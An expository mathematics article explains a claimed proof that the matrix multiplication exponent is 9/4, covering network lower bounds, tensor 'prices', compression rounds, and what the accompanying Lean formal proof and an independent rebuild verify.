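$$t\cdot n_w \cdot w^{\eta}$$

vertices. The case $t=1$ is the bound for a single list. Since sorting brings the cost per input bit down to a constant times $w$, $\eta$ cannot be larger than 1.

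The base-2 logarithm of $n_w$ is $w + 1 + \log_2 w$, which is close to $w$ for large $w$. In terms of the input size $n$, the bound for one list is therefore $n$ times a power of $\log n$, and *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports it in this form.

This growth is very slow. If $\eta$ were 0.1, $w^\eta$ would reach 2 only at $w = 1{,}024$, when the list would have $2^{1024}$ words, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorem may give nothing useful for any list that fits in a computer. But the second half of the proof reaches its contradiction by letting $w$ grow without limit, and any positive power of $w$ eventually exceeds every constant.

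### Why simpler arguments stop at a constant cost per bit

A lower bound of $n_w/3$ vertices is immediate, because a network has to touch every input bit on which the answer depends and each vertex touches at most three. This bound gives only a constant number of vertices per bit, but the theorem requires that number to grow without limit.

The flattening method for matrix multiplication also works for networks. Suppose we separate the first half of the list from the second by cutting $m$ edges of the network. For each of the $2^m$ settings of the bits on these edges, the value is a product of two factors, one that depends only on the first half and one that depends only on the second. The function is the sum of these products. If we write it as a matrix with a row for each first half and a column for each second half, each product becomes a matrix of rank at most 1, so the function's matrix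 has rank at most $2^m$.

For element distinctness, this rank is large. Divide the $4^w$ possible words into $2^{w-1}$ blocks of $2^{w+1}$ words, and look only at lists in which each half takes exactly one word from each block, in a fixed order. Such a list is free of repeats if the two words from every block are different. For a single block, the matrix has 0s on the diagonal and 1s everywhere else, and its rank over any field is at least $2^{w+1}-1$, which is at least $2^w$. The matrix for all the blocks is the product $\otimes$ of these matrices, so the ranks multiply and

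$$2^m \;\ge\; (2^w)^{2^{w-1}}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad m \;\ge\; w\,2^{w-1} = \frac{n_w}{4}.$$

For $w=10$, at least 5,120 edges must connect the two halves of the network. This is still only a constant number of edges per input bit, and no other way of dividing the inputs gives a bound that grows faster. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant showed that some graphs of linear size connect any $k$ of $n$ inputs to any $k$ of $n$ outputs by separate paths. One can turn such a graph into a trivalent network layout that has a constant number of vertices per input bit and enough edges across every division of the inputs to allow any rank. An argument from ranks across cuts therefore cannot prove Theorem 2.2, just as flattening could not raise the lower bound on $\omega$ above 2.

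A counting argument gives far larger lower bounds, but not for any particular function. Over the two-element field, a vertex with three edges has $2^8$ possible tables. Counting these tables and the ways to join the vertices gives fewer than $2^{993{,}000}$ networks with 18,000 vertices and 20 input bits. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ functions of 20 bits, so most of them need more than 18,000 vertices, or 900 per input bit. The difficulty is proving that an explicitly defined function, such as element distinctness, needs a large network.

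### The companion papers and the theory of prices

Go Check Yourself reports that Theorem 2.2 cites two of the companion papers, under the labels oaG and oaP. The labels alone do not show which papers these are or what each contributes to the bound. The Lean version proves the bound without using either paper.

Seven of that day's papers are built on one theory. According to 闻乐 (2026), in *AI首次自己造出数学新理论！OpenAI给张量「定价」，挑战六大课题*, the 86-page *Euclidean geometry in the asymptotic spectrum of tensors* is the foundation. The other six apply the theory to matrix multiplication, the finite Fourier transform, integer multiplication on Turing machines, the separation of Valiant's arithmetic complexity classes, arithmetic circuits for Hamiltonian cycles and the permanent, and the sunflower problem in combinatorics.

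The founding paper places the sides of a tensor at points in space and assigns the tensor a value that depends on where they are. If two points $A$ and $B$ share one bit, the value is the distance between them. If three points share the same bit, it is half the perimeter of their triangle. If each side of the triangle carries a separate bit, as in the multiplication of $2\times2$ matrices, it is the whole perimeter. In an equilateral triangle with sides of length 4, for example, the value is 6 for one bit shared by all three corners and 12 for three separate bits.

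For any finite number of points that share a bit, the price is the mean width of their convex hull, up to a fixed factor. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, and its mean width is its width averaged over all directions. In the plane, the mean width is the perimeter divided by $\pi$, and the factor is $\pi/2$, so the price is half the perimeter. The hull of two points at distance $d$ is a flat shape with perimeter $2d$, so this gives $d$, the same price as before.

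闻乐 explains that the prices have to obey the rules of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum. One rule is that a linear map applied at a single point must never raise the price. We can check it for three points. Suppose $A$ and $B$ share one bit, and $B$ and $C$ share another. A linear map at $B$ can keep only the cases where the two bits agree, and then all three points share one bit. The rule therefore requires

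$$\tfrac12\bigl(|AB|+|BC|+|CA|\bigr) \;\le\; |AB|+|BC| .$$

This rearranges to $|CA| \le |AB|+|BC|$, the ordinary triangle inequality. Conversely, if all three share a bit, $C$ can drop its share by summing over the bit's two values, which leaves a bit shared by $A$ and $B$. The rule then requires $|AB|$ to be at most half the perimeter, which is again the triangle inequality. The founding paper has to prove the rule for all tensors, which is much harder than proving it for shared bits.

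The Fourier transform paper shows how prices can lead to a lower bound on the size of a computation. Its argument, described in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026), concerns linear circuits, in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. A permutation matrix, which only rearranges the inputs, has full rank but needs no gates, so full rank alone does not mean that a matrix needs many gates. The Fourier matrix also has full rank, but it has far more nonzero entries. The paper places the indices at the corners of a rectangle so that the price depends on both rank and the number of nonzero entries. The difference between the two matrices' prices grows as the rectangle widens.

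A further construction turns any small circuit into a matrix of low rank plus a matrix with few nonzero entries. For the Fourier transform, a circuit that is too small would give a sum that cannot exist, which proves the lower bound of order $N\sqrt{\log N}$. The same bound per transform holds when one circuit processes many signals and mixes them. The matrix paper needs this kind of guarantee for lists, though Maier does not say that the proof for lists follows the same steps.

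### Where the constant η comes from

Go Check Yourself describes how the argument in the Lean version produces $\eta$. The proof uses a second positive constant, $\sigma$ (sigma), sets $\eta = \sigma/15$, and argues by contradiction. If the bound failed for this $\eta$, then at infinitely many word lengths some network would test its lists with fewer than $n_w w^\eta$ vertices per list. The proof shows that such networks cannot exist, so the bound holds.

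This proves that $\eta$ exists without giving its value. Dividing by 15 doesn't help, because $\sigma$ has no known value either. Someone may be able to extract a number by replacing each indirect step with an explicit estimate, but determining $\omega$ doesn't require one, because the second half of the proof only uses the fact that $\eta$ is positive.

### Why the bound must cover many lists at once

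A lower bound for one list can't simply be multiplied by $t$ to give a bound for $t$ lists, because many computations take fewer operations per input when they handle many inputs together. For example, multiplying a typical $n\times n$ matrix of real numbers by one vector takes about $n^2$ operations, since the matrix has $n^2$ independent entries. But $n$ vectors side by side form a second matrix, and fast matrix multiplication handles all of them in about $n^{9/4}$ operations, or $n^{5/4}$ per vector. For $n=10{,}000$, ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 operations per vector instead of 100 million.

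Sharing can save even more in Boolean circuits. Dietmar Uhlig proved in 1974 that for the hardest functions of $n$ bits, a circuit can evaluate the function on two different inputs with hardly more gates than it needs for one. A lower bound for one copy of a problem is therefore a poor guide to the average number of gates per copy when many copies share a circuit.

The proof for $\omega$ must deal with this because a small $\omega$ lowers only the average work per copy when we multiply many copies of $\langle2,2,2\rangle$ together. It does not reduce the work for a single $2\times2$ product.

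We can place $t$ copies of a network side by side, each with its own list. Each small tensor in the original network then occurs $t$ times, and we can treat its $t$ copies as one large tensor. If the small tensor represents a matrix product, the large one represents a product of much larger matrices, and a fast algorithm for that product can reduce the number of vertices per list. The resulting network still tests all $t$ lists, but it no longer separates into $t$ independent tests. A lower bound for single lists would not rule out this reduction, but Theorem 2.2 also applies to the combined network and still requires $n_w w^\eta$ vertices per list.

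Testing for repeats by sorting uses about $w$ vertices per input bit, and the theorem rules out anything below $w^\eta$. To reach a contradiction, the proof must use the supposed algorithm to shrink the sorting networks below $w^\eta$ vertices per bit. Since $\eta$ could be any positive number up to 1, one round of shrinking that lowers the exponent of $w$ by a fixed amount may not be enough, so the second half of the proof has to be able to bring the number of vertices per bit below every positive power of $w$.

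## The second half of the proof, that faster multiplication would shrink those networks too far

The second half of the proof assumes that some matrix multiplication algorithm has an exponent below 9/4 and uses that algorithm to rebuild the networks with fewer vertices. The rebuilding can start from networks that sort a list and compare neighbours, which need about $w$ vertices per input bit, and it must bring that number below the minimum of $w^\eta$. Maier names the main steps but leaves out several definitions and the central calculation. The first step, turning a matrix product into a single shared index, is textbook theory.

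### From a triangle to one shared index

Take three vertices of a network, A, B and C, and join each pair by an edge. Bit $j$ runs between A and B, bit $k$ between B and C, and bit $i$ between C and A. Each vertex has a third edge that leads to the rest of the network. Once we fix the bits on these outer edges, each vertex holds a $2\times2$ table, and the triangle contributes

$$\sum_{i,j,k} a_{ij}\,b_{jk}\,c_{ik}.$$

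In other words, we multiply the tables $a$ and $b$ as matrices, weight each entry of the answer by the matching entry of $c$, and add up the results. This is the matrix multiplication tensor $\langle2,2,2\rangle$. If each inner edge carries an index with $n$ values instead of a bit, the tensor is $\langle n,n,n\rangle$. Li contrasts this tensor with the diagonal tensor $\sum_s x_sy_sz_s$, in which all three sides share a single index $s$.

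A bilinear algorithm with $r$ products turns the triangle into a diagonal tensor with $r$ terms. Product number $s$ multiplies a combination $\alpha_s$ of the entries of $a$ by a combination $\beta_s$ of the entries of $b$. The outputs it contributes to determine a combination $\gamma_s$ of the entries of $c$, so

$$\sum_{i,j,k} a_{ij}\,b_{jk}\,c_{ik} \;=\; \sum_{s=1}^{r}\alpha_s(a)\,\beta_s(b)\,\gamma_s(c).$$

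For Strassen's algorithm $r=7$, and the combinations are as follows.

| $s$ | $\alpha_s$, at vertex A | $\beta_s$, at vertex B | $\gamma_s$, at vertex C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a_{11}+a_{22}$ | $b_{11}+b_{22}$ | $c_{11}+c_{22}$ |
| 2 | $a_{21}+a_{22}$ | $b_{11}$ | $c_{21}-c_{22}$ |
| 3 | $a_{11}$ | $b_{12}-b_{22}$ | $c_{12}+c_{22}$ |
| 4 | $a_{22}$ | $b_{21}-b_{11}$ | $c_{11}+c_{21}$ |
| 5 | $a_{11}+a_{12}$ | $b_{22}$ | $c_{12}-c_{11}$ |
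| 6 | $a_{21}-a_{11}$ | $b_{11}+b_{12}$ | $c_{22}$ |
| 7 | $a_{12}-a_{22}$ | $b_{21}+b_{22}$ | $c_{11}$ |

For example, let $a$ have rows $(1,2)$ and $(3,4)$, let $b$ have rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and let $c$ have rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. The product of $a$ and $b$ has rows $(3,2)$ and $(7,4)$, so the triangle's value is $3+2+4=9$. The seven terms on the right are $20,-7,-2,0,0,2,-4$, which also add up to 9.

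The schoolbook method also fits this pattern. Its index $s$ is the triple $(i,j,k)$, which has eight values. In a network whose edges carry bits, going from eight values to seven saves no bits for a single triangle, because either index takes three. It does save bits when many triangles share an index. For a thousand triangles, the schoolbook method has $8^{1000}$ terms and needs a 3,000-bit index, while Strassen's has $7^{1000}$ terms and needs 2,808 bits. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) gives Strassen's bound as $\omega<2.808$, which is the same number as the shared bits per triangle. With the best algorithms, $m$ triangles share an index of about $\omega m$ bits when $m$ is large.

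The tables at the vertices grow in exchange. With Strassen's algorithm, vertex A must hold $\alpha_s(a)$ for seven values of $s$ and both settings of its outer edge, or 14 numbers in total. A vertex with three one-bit edges can hold only eight, so several small vertices must replace each large one. For a table indexed by $q$ bits, a constant times $2^q$ small vertices are enough.

If $\omega$ is smaller than 9/4, then for some fixed size $n$ there is an algorithm that uses fewer than $n^{9/4}$ products, which keeps the number of added vertices under control. Suppose someone could multiply $1{,}024\times1{,}024$ matrices with five million products, fewer than the 5,931,642 that the theorem requires. Ten triangles side by side form one triangle whose edges have 1,024 values each. The algorithm would replace this larger triangle with an index that has five million values, or about 22.3 bits,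 which is 2.23 bits for each of the ten triangles. The algorithm's tables are huge, but their size is fixed, so each group of ten triangles adds the same number of vertices no matter how many lists the network tests.

### From a shared index back to triangles

The opposite conversion is also possible. In 1987 Strassen showed that the tensor $\langle n,n,n\rangle$ degenerates to a diagonal tensor with about $\tfrac34n^2$ terms. To see this, scale the entries on the three sides by $\varepsilon$ to the powers

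$$i^2+2ij,\qquad j^2+2jk,\qquad k^2+2ik .$$

These add up to $(i+j+k)^2$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, only the terms with $i+j+k=0$ remain. Any two of the three indices then determine the third, so each entry on each side occurs in at most one remaining term.

The number of remaining terms depends on how we number the indices. For $n=2$, let $i$ and $j$ be 0 or 1, and let $k$ be $-1$ or 0. Of the eight triples $(i,j,k)$, only $(0,0,0)$, $(0,1,-1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ add up to zero. A $2\times2$ matrix product therefore contains three independent multiplications in the limit. For $n=4$, the best numbering leaves 12 of the 64 terms.

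Since $\log_2\bigl(\tfrac34n^2\bigr)$ is $2\log_2n$ minus a constant, $m$ triangles yield one shared index of almost $2m$ bits. The following table starts with 1,000 triangles, then gives the length of their shared index and the number of triangles that would yield an index of that length. It omits terms that are negligible when there are many triangles.

| Algorithm | Shared bits | Triangles that yield them |
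|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2,808 | 1,404 |
| October 2026 | 2,250 | 1,125 |
| Five million products for $n=1{,}024$ (impossible) | 2,226 | 1,113 |
| Exponent 2 (impossible) | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Converting tensors one way and then back multiplies the number of triangles by $\omega/2$. This factor is never below 1, so the two conversions alone can't compress a network. If a round of compression uses both, it needs another source of savings that outweighs this increase whenever $\omega$ is below 9/4, that is, when the factor is below 9/8. Maier writes that the core of the compression is geometric.

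### What a price measures

Maier describes a price as behaving like a distance between the places where a tensor's shared indices sit, but does not define it. In the founding companion paper, prices obey the rules of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum. The base-2 logarithm of any spectral point obeys these rules, so we can use it as a definition:

$$\text{price}(T)=\log_2\varphi(T).$$

The value of $\log_2\varphi$ on a product $\otimes$ is the sum of its values on the factors, and it never rises when we apply a linear map on one side of a tensor or take a limit. It equals 1 for a bit that all three corners share, because $\varphi$ is 2 on two independent products.

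$|AB|$ denotes the weight of a bit that only A and B share. It is the same in both directions and never negative, and it satisfies the triangle inequality for the same reason that the founding paper's distances do.

Unlike an ordinary distance, $|XY|$ can be zero when $X$ and $Y$ are different corners. For example, if we flatten a tensor by grouping B and C together, the logarithm of the resulting rank gives $|AB|=|AC|=1$ and $|BC|=0$. A bit shared by B and C adds nothing to this logarithm because both of its ends lie in the same group.

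The two conversions limit what a price can be. A triangle with one bit on each side has price $|AB|+|BC|+|CA|$. Since $m$ triangles yield a shared index of almost $2m$ bits, this sum is at least 2. Since about $\omega m$ shared bits yield $m$ triangles, it is at most $\omega$. Hence

$$2\;\le\;|AB|+|BC|+|CA|\;\le\;\omega$$

for every price. Any price that gives the triangle a value above 2 would prove that $\omega>2$. By Strassen's theorem the largest value of the sum is exactly $\omega$, so if the exponent is 9/4, a price with that value must exist.

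The founding paper's distances in the plane don't provide one directly, because they give three separate bits twice the value of one bit shared by all three points, whatever the shape of the triangle. This follows from Morgan Crofton's classical formula, by which the measure of the set of lines that cross a segment is proportional to the segment's length. Each line divides the three corners into two groups and so defines a flattening. A line that separates the corners crosses two sides of the triangle, so it counts two bits for the three separate ones and one for the shared one. For tensors made of shared bits, the value in the plane is an average over all these flattenings, and an average of bounds that each give 2 also gives 2.

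### The tripod with three equal arms

Three distances that satisfy the triangle inequality always fit on a tripod, a figure with three arms that meet at a centre. Distances between corners are measured along the arms. The arm at A has length

$$\tfrac12\bigl(|AB|+|AC|-|BC|\bigr),$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. Together the three arms are half as long as the perimeter.

According to Maier, the critical configuration is a tripod with three equal arms, which yields the ratio 9/4. Maier doesn't give the paper's calculation, but we can work out the shape from the October bounds for rectangular matrices if we take $\omega=9/4$ as given.

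Take a price for which the three sides add up to 9/4, and let $d$ be the price of one of them. Now let that side carry $k$ times as many bits as the other two. This is the tensor for multiplying an $n\times n^k$ matrix by an $n^k\times n$ matrix, or a version of it with the sides exchanged, which has the same exponent. For $k\ge\frac12$ the October algorithms give an exponent of at most $1+k+\frac1{4k}$. The price can't exceed the exponent, so

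$$\Bigl(\frac94-d\Bigr)+kd\;\le\;1+k+\frac1{4k}.$$

Subtracting $\frac94$ from both sides and factoring the right-hand side gives

$$(k-1)\,d\;\le\;(k-1)\Bigl(1-\frac1{4k}\Bigr).$$

For $k>1$, dividing by $k-1$ gives $d\le1-\frac1{4k}$. For $k<1$, $k-1$ is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality and gives $d\ge1-\frac1{4k}$. As $k$ approaches 1 from either side, $1-\frac1{4k}$ approaches $\frac34$, so $d=\frac34$.

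The same holds for each of the three sides. Each arm therefore has length

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac34+\tfrac34-\tfrac34\Bigr)=\tfrac38,$$

and the three arms are equal. Their total length is $\frac98$, while a bit shared by all three corners costs 1. The ratio between the price of the triangle and the price of the shared bit is

$$\frac{3\cdot\frac34}{1}=\frac94 .$$

The next table compares this price with the two others, always in units of one bit shared by all three corners.

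| Price | $\lvert AB\rvert,\ \lvert BC\rvert,\ \lvert CA\rvert$ | Arms at A, B, C | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening with B and C together | $1,\ 0,\ 1$ | $1,\ 0,\ 0$ | $2$ |
| Equilateral triangle in the plane | $\frac23,\ \frac23,\ \frac23$ | $\frac13,\ \frac13,\ \frac13$ | $2$ |
| Critical price | $\frac34,\ \frac34,\ \frac34$ | $\frac38,\ \frac38,\ \frac38$ | $\frac94$ |

Under the first two weightings, a shared bit has the same weight as the three arms together. Under the critical weighting, it has only $\frac89$ of their weight. The inverse ratio, $\frac98$, is also the factor lost when the best possible algorithm is used to convert triangles to a shared index and back.

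This calculation explains why the critical tripod has equal arms, but it can't prove the lower bound, because it starts from a price that exists only if $\omega$ is at least 9/4. If $\omega$ were 2.23, every price would give the triangle a value of at most 2.23, and the critical price in the last row of the table would not exist. The November paper avoids this assumption by compressing networks to derive a contradiction from any exponent below 9/4.

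### Sorting and table lookup inside a network

Maier lists "sphere tensors", sorting and table lookup as the three tools that carry out the compression inside the networks, but does not define sphere tensors or describe their role. Sorting and lookup are standard operations, and the comparators that sort a list in the test for repeats also make lookup efficient.

Table lookup means fetching the entry at a given address. The direct method uses selectors, small circuits that use one address bit to choose between two data bits. In a table with 1,024 one-bit entries, the first address bit reduces the candidates to 512, the second to 256, and so on, so one lookup takes 1,023 selectors. Looking up 1,024 addresses in the same table this way takes 1,047,552 selectors.

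We can answer all the queries together by sorting. Suppose the table has the entries 1, 1, 0, 1 at addresses 0 to 3, and the queries are for addresses 2, 0 and 2. We make a record for each table entry and each query, then sort the records by address, putting the table entry before the queries at each address.

| Address | Record | Value before copying | Value after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | table entry | 1 | 1 |
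| 0 | second query | | 1 |
| 1 | table entry | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | table entry | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | first query | | 0 |
| 2 | third query | | 0 |
| 3 | table entry | 1 | 1 |

Each query copies the value from the record above it. A second sort, by the queries' original positions, puts the answers in the right order: 0, 1, 0.

For 1,024 entries and 1,024 queries, each sort handles 2,048 records. Batcher's network uses 58,367 comparators per sort, so the two sorts take 116,734. A comparator is larger than a selector because it must handle a whole record, but its size grows only with the length of the record. For about a million entries and as many queries, the direct method takes 1.1 trillion selectors, while the two sorts take 445 million comparators. The advantage of sorting grows with the size of the table.

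Tensor networks can also use a guessed value in place of a computed one, which ordinary circuits cannot do. The guessed bits sit on inner edges, so the sum runs over all possible guesses, and vertices that check the guess contribute a 0 whenever it is wrong. The result is right as long as exactly one guess passes the check. If two passed, the network would count the result twice, and over the two-element field the two copies would cancel.

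Lookup by sorting also fits the proof's use of many lists at once, because the work of sorting a large table can be spread over a million queries instead of being done for just one. The lower bound from the first half also covers this kind of sharing.

### Compressing again and again

A round of compression applies the supposed algorithm to many copies of a network side by side. The result must again be a network in which each vertex touches at most three edges, and it must use fewer vertices per list than the old one.

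The step can be repeated. The new network is of the same kind as the old one, so the supposed algorithm applies to it again. It also solves the same problem, so the lower bound applies to it too, and the bound per list doesn't fall as the number of lists grows.

A fixed number of rounds can produce a contradiction only if each round lowers the power of $w$. If each round only halved the number of vertices, two rounds would reduce $w$ vertices per input bit to $w/4$, and any fixed number of rounds would leave a constant multiple of $w$. For large $w$, that is far above $w^\eta$ whenever $\eta<1$.

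A fixed percentage saving can compound into a power saving over many levels. Strassen's algorithm saves an eighth of the products at each of $\log_2n$ levels, which reduces $n^3$ to $n^{2.81}$. Similarly, saving one per cent at each of $\log_2w$ levels would multiply the amount of computation by about $w^{-0.0145}$.

Maier gives no figures for a round, so these numbers are only an example. Suppose each round combines $M$ copies of the network and changes the number of vertices per input bit from $S$ to $K\,S^{0.9}$, where the constant $K$ covers the overhead of the new tables, the sorting and the lookups. Starting from $w$ vertices per bit, we get the following.

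| | Lists tested together | Vertices per input bit | For $w=10^6$ and $K=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1$ | $w$ | 1,000,000 |
| After one round | $M$ | $K\,w^{0.9}$ | 251,189 |
| After two rounds | $M^2$ | $K^{1.9}\,w^{0.81}$ | 72,444 |

In the second round, the cost $S$ includes the first round's overhead of $K$, so that overhead is also raised to the power 0.9. The second round then contributes another factor of $K$, which brings the total overhead to $K^{1.9}$. After $k$ rounds the exponent of $w$ is $0.9^k$, and the total overhead never exceeds $K^{10}$, since $1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=10$.

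If $\eta$ were 0.1, the exponent would drop below 0.1 after 22 rounds, because $0.9^{22}\approx0.0985$. The overhead would still be a constant, so for large enough $w$ the network would have fewer than $w^{0.1}$ vertices per bit, which the first half of the proof rules out. This may require an enormous word length, which is no obstacle because the lower bound holds for all sufficiently large $w$. With $K=10$ and 22 rounds, $w$ would have to exceed about $10^{5{,}920}$, and with a 23rd round about $10^{800}$.

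The same calculation works for any positive $\eta$. A smaller $\eta$ requires more rounds (44 for $\eta=0.01$), but the number of rounds depends only on $\eta$, not on $w$, so the proof doesn't need a specific value for $\eta$.

The October algorithms provide a check on this reasoning. They reach every exponent above 9/4, so assuming an algorithm with such an exponent can't lead to a contradiction. If a round of compression still lowered the power of $w$ with an algorithm of exponent 2.26, the proof would imply something false. The savings in each round must therefore vanish before the exponent rises above 9/4. When the exponent is below 9/4 by any fixed amount, however small, the savings must be large enough to lower the power of $w$.

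### Which ingredients were new

Most of the algebra is old. Researchers since Strassen have described bilinear algorithms by replacing a triangle with a shared index, and his asymptotic spectrum dates from the 1980s. The October proof had already used the spectrum to obtain the upper bound from polynomial multiplication. Tensor networks, which physicists use to describe quantum states, also predate this proof.

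The combinatorial part consists of the lists, the sorting and the lookups. Batcher's sorting networks date from 1968, and answering many queries by sorting them together with the table is a standard technique for circuits and parallel computers. The November paper added a reason to use these methods for matrix multiplication. Earlier lower bounds came from studying the tensor $\langle n,n,n\rangle$ itself, by flattening it or setting some of its entries to zero. The new proof is about a different problem, testing a list for repeats, and uses matrix multiplication only to make its networks smaller.

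The geometric part is new. Strassen's theory already contained functions with the properties of a price. The companion papers of 24 November introduced the geometry of points, distances and mean widths, and the matrix paper derived its compression from the equal-armed tripod. Maier finds the structure of this part clear but notes that it is long and relies on other new manuscripts. The lower bound for networks that test many lists together is also new.

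## What has been checked by computer and what has not

OpenAI released a Lean proof of $\omega = 9/4$ with the paper. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to check the 111 pages by hand to confirm the theorem. Someone still has to read the formal statement to confirm that it means what its title suggests, because Lean doesn't check this.

### What a person still has to read

A formal theorem consists of a statement and a proof. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that each step of the proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a wrong statement. A two-line file appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 =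 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although no proof of it can pass.

A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the wrong theorem then has a valid proof. A formal proof may also be of a different result from the paper's main one. According to Xena, OpenAI's October collection included Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper's fifth section.

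How much a person has to read depends on how many definitions the statement needs. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalized, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000. The matrix multiplication statement needs far fewer. Maier, who read the file containing OpenAI's formal statement, calls it short and readable.

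OpenAI packaged that file as a challenge for Lean's *Comparator*, a tool that checks that a proof establishes exactly the statement in the challenge file and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A reader who wants to know what OpenAI proved can therefore read the challenge file and ignore the rest of the code.

### The formal statement

The file defines straight-line programs. Each step of such a program takes an input or a constant from the field, or adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. Every operation counts as one unit. The following program computes the top-left entry of the product of two $2\times2$ matrices.

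| Step | Result | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| $t_1 = x_{11}+y_{21}$ | $x_{11}+y_{21}$ | 1 |
| $t_2 = x_{12}+y_{11}$ | $x_{12}+y_{11}$ | 2 |
| $t_3 = t_1t_2$ | $x_{11}x_{12}+x_{11}y_{11}+x_{12}y_{21}+y_{11}y_{21}$ | 3 |
| $t_4 = x_{11}x_{12}$ | $x_{11}x_{12}$ | 4 |
| $t_5 = y_{11}y_{21}$ | $y_{11}y_{21}$ | 5 |
| $t_6 = t_3-t_4$ | $x_{11}y_{11}+x_{12}y_{21}+y_{11}y_{21}$ | 6 |
| $t_7 = t_6-t_5$ | $x_{11}y_{11}+x_{12}y_{21}$ | 7 |

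The schoolbook method needs only three units for this entry. The trick saves multiplications on larger matrices, because we can reuse $t_4$ for every entry in the same row of the answer and $t_5$ for every entry in the same column. For even $n$, it multiplies two $n\times n$ matrices with $\frac12n^3+n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$. It isn't a bilinear algorithm, since it multiplies $x$ entries by each other and mixes $x$ and $y$ entries in one factor, but the formal theorem covers programs of this kind too.

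The last line of the table has to equal the matrix entry as a polynomial, not just in value.

The file then defines the exponent as the infimum of the growth rates that such programs can achieve. This is the usual definition of $\omega$, except that the programs don't use division. The theorem states that this exponent equals $9/4$ over every field. The formalization also proves exact results for rectangular matrices.

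The exponent $9/4$ is some evidence that the definitions are right. An accidental mistake in the definition of a program or its cost would most likely have led to an exponent of 0, 2 or 3, or to no provable value, rather than to the upper bound that several mathematicians had already proved by other means. Xena argues similarly about finite simple groups, where the best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

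### Circuits that divide

The theorem in the manuscript allows division, and the formal one doesn't. Maier lists this as the first caveat about the formal proof. Division can do real work in a circuit. The formula

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac1x-\dfrac1{x+1}} = x(x+1)$$

multiplies two quantities using three divisions and no multiplication. So we need a reason why division can't lower the exponent, and Strassen supplied one in 1973.

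As in the conversion to bilinear algorithms, we shift the inputs by constants and keep only the constant, linear and quadratic parts of each intermediate result. Suppose the circuit divides $u$ by $v$ to get $q$. Then $qv = u$, and comparing the parts of each degree gives

$$
q_0=\frac{u_0}{v_0},\qquad
q_1=\frac{u_1-q_0v_1}{v_0},\qquad
q_2=\frac{u_2-q_0v_2-q_1v_1}{v_0}.
$$

The only denominator left is $v_0$, a constant that the shift makes nonzero, so dividing by it means multiplying by the constant $1/v_0$. We can compute $q_0$ in advance. Then $q_1$ takes three operations and $q_2$ takes five, so eight operations without division replace each division. A multiplication also becomes at most eight operations, and an addition or subtraction becomes two. A circuit with $S$ operations therefore becomes a straight-line program with at most $8S$ operations, and the factor of 8 does not change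 the exponent.

The shift can fail over a finite field. Modulo 2, the only constants are 0 and 1. In the formula above, the denominator $x$ is zero at $x=0$ and the denominator $x+1$ is zero at $x=1$, so no shift works. This is why Strassen's result is about infinite fields.

But a circuit over a finite field also works over any larger field, including infinite ones such as the field of fractions of polynomials with coefficients modulo 2. The formal theorem covers these infinite fields too, so division can't lower the exponent over a finite field either.

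The computer check also omits the lower bound of $n^{9/4}/2$ nonscalar gates for each matrix size $n$, which follows from $\omega = 9/4$ by the two classical inequalities.

Both arguments could be formalized, but so far only human readers have checked them. They are short, about fifty years old, and use nothing from the new manuscript except the value of $\omega$. An error in the manuscript's long geometric part would not invalidate either argument.

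### The rebuild of 5 December

Maier read the challenge file but did not build the library or run the check. On 30 November he knew of no independent run of Comparator. On 5 December Go Check Yourself published an independent rebuild of the formal proof.

The site's articles are signed "Sonny", with no surname. A fact sheet from Go Check Yourself (2026) lists SonnyChecksIn as the GitHub account for its public releases and counts 54 deposits on Zenodo, a public archive for research data, including one for this rebuild. The claim here is that certain files pass certain programs. Anyone with a large enough computer can test that, so it matters less that the author is unknown than it would for a judgment about mathematics.

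The rebuild covered the 592 modules, or files, on which the theorem $\omega = 9/4$ depends, 257,771 lines in total. That is not a lot to compile compared with Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines and, according to the Xena post, required a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Apart from OpenAI's own files, the rebuild used only Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics, whose contents human experts check. It ran none of OpenAI's build scripts.

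A Lean file can build without error and still not prove what it appears to prove. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* gives seven tiny Lean files that all build without error. One correctly proves that $2+2=4$, but five appear to prove that $2+2=5$ and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of these six. A third skips the kernel during the build, and only a fresh check of the finished proof catches it. The remaining three tamper with definitions or types. They pass every automatic check, so only a person who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

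*Go Check Yourself* ran both kinds of automatic test on the matrix theorem. Two separate checking programs, one written in C++ and the other in Rust, accepted the finished proof. The Rust program checked 95,910 definitions and theorems. Using two programs is a sensible precaution because Lean has had a bug that made its kernel unsound, and a false proof would now have to pass both.

The list of axioms contained only the three standard ones:

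- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- When one groups objects into classes, related objects belong to the same class.
- One can pick an element from any collection that is not empty.

Most formal mathematics in Lean uses these axioms. The third also allows a proof by contradiction to show that a number exists without computing it, which is how the proof obtains the constant $\eta$ in the lower bound for networks. The rebuild showed no added axioms and no uses of "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof in Lean.

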